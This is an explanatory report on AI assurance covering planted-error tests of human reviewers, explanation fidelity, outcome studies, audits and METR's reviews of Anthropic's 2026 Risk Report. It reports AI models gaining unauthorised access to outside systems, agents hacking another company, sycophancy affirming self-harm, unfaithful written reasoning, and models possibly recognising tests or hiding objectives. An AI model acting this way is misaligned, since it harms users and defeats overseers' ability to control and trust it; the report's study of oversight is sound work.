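In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos, changing some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Twelve experts scored 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and could revise their own. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They also rated how far they agreed with each AI score. These ratings separated the 26 valid planted errors from 80 correct scores with an AUROC of 0.77, so a planted error drew less agreement than a correct score about 77% of the time. On the unaltered scores,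 the AI's help reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. This improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments.

The bank could run a similar test that counts detections and false alarms directly. For example, the assessor could give the bank's reviewers 100 planted wrongful refusals mixed with 1,900 refusals that a panel of senior staff has confirmed as correct.

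| Type of refusal | Reviewers overturn it | Reviewers let it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Planted wrongful refusal | 70 | 30 |
| Correct refusal | 95 | 1,805 |

The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 78%, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If 2% of the agent's refusals in service were wrongful, the reviewers would correct 140 of the 200 wrongful refusals in every 10,000. They would also overturn 490 of the 9,800 correct refusals.

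The reviewers would therefore correct 140 wrongful refusals but add 490 wrongful payments, raising the total number of wrong decisions from 200 to 550. They would still be worth having if the bank considered a wrongful refusal at least 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment. The test measures the two rates, but the bank has to decide how to weigh the errors. A regulator setting a pass mark for Article 14 would have to make the same decision.

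The result depends on how the assessor plants the errors. They should resemble the agent's real mistakes, and the bank has to remove them before any customer receives a letter. They should also be rare, because reviewers who seldom see an error may pay less attention than those in the studies with radiologists, physicians and video experts, where between about 28% and 50% of the advice was wrong. Airport security services address this by occasionally inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans during normal work. The bank could similarly plant a few errors each week, which would also show whether detection declines over time.

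A comparison group would show how much the agent influences its reviewers. If reviewers who don't see the agent's decision refuse 15 of the 100 planted cases, while those who see it let 30 refusals stand, seeing the decision probably explains the difference. The bank might then have its reviewers decide each case before they see the agent's decision.

Agents that take many actions are harder to oversee. Casper and Mindermann report that Perplexity and Anthropic have both identified approval fatigue as a weakness. Users who receive many confirmation requests start to approve actions without looking. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users appear to approve more actions automatically, but also to interrupt agents more often. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of oversight. An assessor could instead plant a harmful step in a long run and record whether the user stops the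 agent before the harm becomes irreversible.

The method is developed enough for a bank to use now, at least for errors that somebody can confirm. The main obstacles are the work involved and the lack of a required standard. The method is less suitable for errors that no reviewer could recognise from the available information, because a low detection rate would then be a poor measure of the reviewers' attention.

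### Do explanations help?

Explanations might help overseers by showing them where a system went wrong, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 316 people in which explanations from a language model led participants to rely on an AI's predictions more often without making their decisions more accurate. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

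*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no benefit from explanations either. Participants saw an AI's prediction first and then an explanation of it. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The sample was small, so the study does not rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

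Giving people material to reach their own conclusion may be more useful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways for an AI assistant to help people check facts, using examples on which the assistant had low confidence. Some displays raised people's accuracy when the assistant was right but lowered it when the assistant was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing only the evidence and search results raised accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on examples the assistant would have judged correctly, without reducing accuracy on the others.

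*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides similar evidence from 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers helped people with the questions it had got right, but made no meaningful difference on those it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

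This suggests that the bank should show reviewers the customer's letter, the purchase record and the relevant rule before they see the agent's argument for refusing. The bank could then use the planted errors to test whether this display works better than the old one.

### Does the explanation match the cause?

An explanation's fidelity is how well it matches what produced the system's answer. Fidelity is separate from whether people find the explanation clear or useful. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, for example, the explanations showed that the generic AI gave applicants a better grade for being male, but participants followed the AI anyway.

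That experiment used LIME, a method that makes small changes to an input, observes how the system's answers change, and fits a simple formula to the results. An assessor can measure the formula's fidelity by checking how often it agrees with the system on other altered inputs. A formula that agrees in 95 of 100 cases describes the system well for inputs of that kind, though perhaps not for very different ones.

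Fidelity is harder to measure when the explanation is text generated by a language model. Suppose the refund agent refuses a request and its stated reason is that the receipt was illegible. The assessor can run the request again with a legible receipt. If the agent still refuses and gives a different reason, the first reason was probably not decisive.

The assessor also has to look for causes that the explanation leaves out. One way is to pair each of 1,000 requests with a copy that differs only in whether the shop or the bank bears the cost. Suppose the agent's decision changes in 80 of these pairs, but also in 20 of 1,000 pairs of identical requests because its answers vary. Who bears the cost then probably accounts for about 60 of the 80 changes. If the agent mentions the cost in only 12 of its explanations for those 80 pairs, it discloses this influence at most about 20% of the time.

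These tests can prove that explanations are unfaithful, but a good result covers only the influences the assessor thought to vary. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic research suggesting that models' written reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind their answers.

Casper and Mindermann also mention work at Google DeepMind on two related properties, legibility and coverage. Written reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and has good coverage if it contains the steps needed to reach the answer. Both help an overseer, but neither guarantees fidelity, because a model could write a clear and complete argument for a decision it reached for another reason. Methods exist for testing the fidelity of stated reasoning, but nobody has established how often they miss an influence that testers did not suspect.

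### Mental health, inequality and redress

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* distinguishes a system's outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, from its outcomes, which are its effects on people and institutions over time. Tests of outputs can miss serious outcomes. Casper and Mindermann give the example of GPT-4o in April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to identify the model's excessive sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

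Researchers have several designs for studying outcomes.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Give an assistant to some volunteers but not to others | Whether the assistant causes a change, for example in loneliness | Volunteers may use it differently from ordinary users |
| Staged rollout | Release a new version to a small group, then to more people | Whether the new version does more harm than the old one | It may lack a group that uses no assistant |
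| Uplift study | Compare how well people do a task with and without AI | How much the AI helps, for example in planning an attack | The task may differ from a real attempt |
| Analysis of existing data | Look for trends in online posts, usage logs or incident reports | Early signs of an unexpected effect | Other causes may explain the trend |

Trials of rare harms have to be very large. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a mental health crisis in a given year, and an AI assistant raises this to 1.2 in 1,000. Researchers would need to follow about 430,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could run such a study, but few outside researchers could. Outside researchers could instead measure a more common effect, such as a change in sleep or mood, but they would then need evidence that it predicts crises.

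Results also arrive late. The trial of physicians with ChatGPT-4o ran in mid-2025, but the later trial with traffic-light warnings already used ChatGPT-5.1. Existing data can provide earlier warnings if someone looks in time. Casper and Mindermann describe a 2026 analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that discussions of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported it. Such posts could have prompted a proper study, although they cannot show how common dependence was or whether ChatGPT caused it.

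A result may not transfer to other users or countries. A trial with healthy adults provides little evidence about teenagers with depression, and an assistant that comforts people where therapy is scarce might replace better help where therapy is easy to get.

Inequality is also difficult to study because an AI tool can help some people by disadvantaging others. If researchers give half of a group of job seekers a tool for writing applications, that half may get more interviews. But if the number of jobs stays the same, those interviews could be ones the other half would otherwise have had, and the trial would overstate the tool's benefit. Researchers could instead give the tool to everyone in some towns and compare whole towns, but they would then have perhaps 40 towns to compare instead of 40,000 people. Usage data leave out people who don't use the technology. Casper and Mindermann put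 the number who don't use generative AI at 6.8 billion, and some of them may still lose work or be refused a loan because of it.

Redress means that people wronged by a system can find out, challenge the decision and obtain a remedy. Casper and Mindermann note that the AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions, but an explanation is not a remedy. A bank could measure redress by having staff reassess a random sample of refused refunds. Suppose they find 50 wrongly refused customers, of whom ten had complained and eight had been paid. The complaints department could report that it remedied 80% of these complaints, although only 16% of the wronged customers received their money. This check requires access to the bank's records and some staff time, but no new technology.

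### Compliance, relationships and judgement

Some researchers think the search for better measurements misses much of what people need to trust AI. In *Assuring trustworthy AI*, Guo, Foster and Buckley (2026) review 90 research and policy documents and distinguish two approaches. Hierarchical assurance provides documentary evidence that a system complies with legal, ethical and technical criteria set in advance. Relational assurance aims to increase stakeholders' confidence that the system is trustworthy. They found that hierarchical strategies prevail and relational ones receive little attention, and they propose using both throughout a system's life.

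The bank might follow a hierarchical strategy by compiling a file showing that the agent meets each refund rule. Under a relational strategy, it might let a panel of customers choose which refusals to examine, question the staff responsible and see what changed as a result.

The disagreement is partly about what trust is. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), based on discussions among heads of interdisciplinary institutes at George Washington University, describes four views. The technocratic view treats trust as something to measure, while the relational view grounds it in people's agency and a social contract. The critical view sets trust against power, and the pragmatic view focuses on everyday verification. The paper argues that trustworthy AI lacks an agreed definition because of these different worldviews, not because of a technical gap. Mehrotra and colleagues similarly describe trustworthiness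 as a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it.

These critics are right that some questions have no technical answer. Langer and colleagues point out that several definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once, so somebody has to choose between them. People affected by a system have a strong claim to take part in that choice. They may also know of harms that the assessor would not think to measure, such as customers giving up because the complaint form doesn't work on their phones.

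But participation cannot replace measurement where the claim is factual. A panel of customers can decide that a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, but they cannot learn from discussion how many wrongful refusals the reviewers miss. Human judgement can also be biased. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, some professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

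Relational assurance could also raise people's confidence in a system that does not deserve it. The bank could test for this by showing one customer panel its current agent and another a version with known faults, giving both the same meetings, documents and chances to ask questions. If both panels ended up equally confident, the process would be increasing trust without helping people judge whether the agent was trustworthy.

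## Audits and outside reviews of developers' safety claims

Customers cannot test the bank's refund agent, and even an outside assessor has to rely on the bank's records for many facts. Much of assurance therefore consists of examining an organisation's procedures, paperwork and staff. This can establish that a procedure exists and that people followed it, but not that a system is safe, because the procedure itself may not work.

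Suppose the bank changed its agent 40 times last year and skipped the required retest after four of the changes. An auditor who compares all 40 changes with the dated test results will find the omissions, while one who checks a random ten has about a 30% chance of missing all four. Anyone can repeat the check and calculate its error rate, so it comes close to an established method. But if the retest cannot detect a tendency to refuse valid requests, the agent could have that tendency even if the bank ran the retest after every change.

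### Certificates for management systems

Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation governs its AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, select controls from a list and justify any it leaves out, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier reads the organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

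The standard sets no maximum error rate for any system. One bank might tolerate an agent that wrongly refuses one valid request in five, while another allows at most one in 100. Both could obtain a certificate if they had assessed the risk and documented their decision.

A certificate gives some reason to expect fewer careless failures, but they still happen. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company later disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, which it had not noticed at the time. An auditor could find such a gap without any new science by comparing the safeguards a developer has listed with those that are actually running.

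### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes audits that go well beyond management systems. Outsiders would use non-public information to verify a frontier developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm inside it even if it is never released. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which are natural candidates to carry out such audits.

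The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the conclusion depends on | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Largely on information from the company | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
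| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks as a whole | On few untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, with continuous verification | Holds even if the company tries to deceive the auditor in ways that matter | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers. At every level, they want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and they want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. At a higher level, the auditor takes less on trust, but the audit still has no known error rate.

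Reviews from 2025 show that current practice relies heavily on trusting developers. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers used internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have held up if a developer had tried to game the review.

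To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the records are complete. A developer could give auditors every log it admits to having while running another model on undisclosed chips. If a company has 100,000 chips and can account for 97% of their running time over a year, the missing 3% equals 3,000 chips running all year, which is enough for a lot of undisclosed training.

The highest assurance levels need methods that are not ready. A full cryptographic proof of a large training run would take one prover thousands of years at present speeds, and attestation still lacks independent testing on AI chips. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could analyse or summarise information too sensitive for auditors to see, but those systems would themselves need assurance. They recommend funding research on these methods and running early pilots of AAL-3 and later AAL-4.

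Even after an AAL-4 audit showed that the company was not deceiving the auditor, the model could still be deceiving the company. An honest developer can be wrong about its own model, and no method yet exists to confirm that a model has no hidden objective.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of a developer's safety argument. The 186-page report covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. In one section, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in the previous edition, as ai.rud.is points out.

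The argument has eight main claims. Six of them concern the models and the safeguards around them.

| What could go wrong, or prevent harm | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Misalignment that Anthropic already knows about causes harm | Low expected harm |
| A model has severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed | Very unlikely |
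| A model has severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and Anthropic has not noticed it | Low expected harm |
| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

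Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" judgement in the third row on four lines of evidence. Two of them, its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones, each make unnoticed misalignment "unlikely". The other two, experiments with deliberately adversarial training and an examination of how it trained these models, each make it "somewhat unlikely". The combined judgement is stronger than the judgement from any single line of evidence, which is reasonable only if each line could be wrong independently of the others.

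The good record of earlier models and the good assessment of the current ones may not be independent evidence. If models recognise when someone is testing them, that could explain both results, and the second would add little to the first.

Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes. This was already METR's main disagreement with the company's earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed in March 2026.

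### Why METR agreed, and why it was not satisfied

METR responded to the August argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mostly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

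Anthropic argued that its models were probably well aligned, that safeguards would probably work, and that the models could not do much harm covertly. METR reached the same conclusion mostly because of the third claim, so its reasoning is close to an inability argument and will stop holding as models improve.

Capability is also becoming harder to measure. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on an open-ended research task. This result does not refute Anthropic's claim about covert abilities, because writing software is a different skill from acting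 covertly. But it does show that METR was already running out of tests hard enough to produce the kind of evidence it trusted most.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not check it against logs, code or interviews. That version included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too confident in the safeguards.

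Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed only minor wording and some methodology, without altering their conclusions. The criticism that remains suggests that Anthropic used its power sparingly in this case. But a right of veto limits what readers can infer from published reviews, because they never see the reviews that companies block.

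### A factor of two

METR had much better access when it reviewed the same report's section on the risk that AI could dangerously accelerate research. METR had been dissatisfied with the previous edition too. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence from outside the report, much of it non-public.

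The public version of the August report acknowledged that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that the company added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible".

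METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. That is below two, but the difference is too small to mean much. If the estimate has a standard error of 10%, there is roughly a 44% chance that the true value is above two, before allowing for Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

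Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

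A separate METR assessment, published the same day as the review, found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The faster pace also affects the October verdict on misalignment. If the risk seems low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, an argument that would have held for a year at the old pace might now hold for six months.

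Few outsiders can check METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means the public can see little of the evidence behind METR's judgement.

### Assessors inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should work inside AI companies, because testing a finished model comes too late. A misaligned model might cause harm while only the developer is using it. Many risks also depend on procedures that a test of the model cannot reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it. Apollo adds that a test of the final version could not have caught problems like those in the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked another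 AI company. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but its argument about timing is sound.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explained that some of its evidence could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would show this evidence to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

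OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

| Review | Access | What the developer may do before publication |
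|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | The internal report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, though METR may disclose whether its findings depend on it |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Employee-like | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
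| Four assessors at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | Redact confidential information and request delays |

The terms have improved quickly. The right to disclose that something was redacted is especially useful because an unmarked omission misleads readers, who could give a conclusion less weight if they knew it depended on hidden evidence.

Preparing material for an outside assessor can also reveal problems before the assessor examines it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August discovered a set that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found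 the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, and staff already knew what those incidents looked like.

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of examiners who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company can revoke. The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic could end its agreement with METR after a critical report, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiner.

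The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It also states on its website that the companies it has assessed have provided access and tokens, which it uses for its research and engineering. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Free use of Anthropic's models comes close to such dependence.

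Staff also move between the two organisations. Benton (2026) announced a move to METR two weeks after leaving Anthropic, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for moves in either direction. Benton believes that every frontier company underinvests in safety, so leniency is not the obvious worry in this case, and METR gains someone who knows how Anthropic works. But the cooling-off rule also has to apply to people with friendlier views of the companies.

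METR's conclusions in October and November were uncomfortable for Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced METR. Readers still cannot tell which questions a more distant assessor would have asked. To address this, two teams with different funders could assess the same company separately and compare their findings. EconoTimes also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

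### Building a profession and writing standards

Assurance is already a sizeable business outside the frontier companies. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It acknowledges that the quality of what they sell is unclear. Some organisations issue certificates of competence, but none of them is accredited by the national accreditation service.

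The government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms. It chose to begin with individuals. A consortium will first write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that assurance work requires, and list the information that assessors need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme may follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The government has also set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

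The roadmap rejects immediate certification of processes because best practice is still emerging, and certification might end up "inferring consensus where it does not exist". Approval can also be slow. It took an average of six months to a year under one cybersecurity scheme, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

Setting qualifications for auditors first avoids standardizing audit methods before they are mature, but it does not improve the methods themselves. An auditor's qualifications do not validate a deception probe, for example. The main benefit may be that a professional with a code of ethics and a reputation to protect is more likely to refuse to sign a claim that the evidence does not support.

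The EU relies more on law. Under its AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the European Commission has requested and formally recognised, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and other subjects. They missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft reached public consultation in October 2025 and covered quality management, so the organisational standard was ahead of most of the technical ones.

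The EU has since postponed the duties that these standards are meant to support. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the duties for high-risk systems will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The bank's loan-scoring system would fall under the earlier date, but its refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

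The delay gives standards writers more time, but they may still lack methods to write down. A standard can require a provider to test for known kinds of error and keep the results, but it cannot specify a test for hidden objectives until someone has validated one. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the Act also lets providers assess their own conformity, so an outside auditor may never look at the evidence.

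### Should certification wait for better methods?

Brundage and colleagues want auditing to start now because companies cannot publish everything that matters, and outsiders have good reason to distrust a company that checks its own work. Customers and insurers also need a basis for decisions they are already making. Early audits also train auditors and force companies to organise their records, which is how Anthropic's fourth incident came to light.

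In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, worries that people talk about verifying and auditing in ways the science can't yet support. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should behave more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that readers can judge both the company and the investigator.

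The two positions agree on more than they seem to, since Brundage and colleagues also fear that auditing could become a checkbox exercise and want auditors to choose their own methods rather than just validate a company's. They disagree about how far a trusted conclusion can replace public evidence. For a narrow question with a known method, such as whether staff retested every change, an auditor's word is usually enough. For the risk of losing control of AI, experts disagree about what the evidence means, so outsiders also need to check the auditor's judgement. METR's redacted assessment is a useful warning for the public, but it gives other scientists little to test.

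Certification can therefore begin with claims that already have a sound method, as long as certificates do not cover the rest. Buyers may still read certificates too broadly. A company may advertise that it is "certified for responsible AI", and few customers will look up what the certifier examined. Companies also have a reason to choose lenient auditors. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement and a government-backed body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

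Such a body could also measure how often audits miss faults. It might plant faults in a set of company records, such as missing test results and a safeguard that stopped running in March, and give the same records to several audit teams. This test would require no progress in understanding AI models and would give buyers a reason to prefer one auditor over another.

An honest certificate for the bank could state that staff retested the agent after 36 of 40 changes and that the agent paid 97% of valid test requests. It would name the model version and lapse when the supplier changed the model. It would also state that nobody had established whether the model had a hidden tendency to refuse valid requests.
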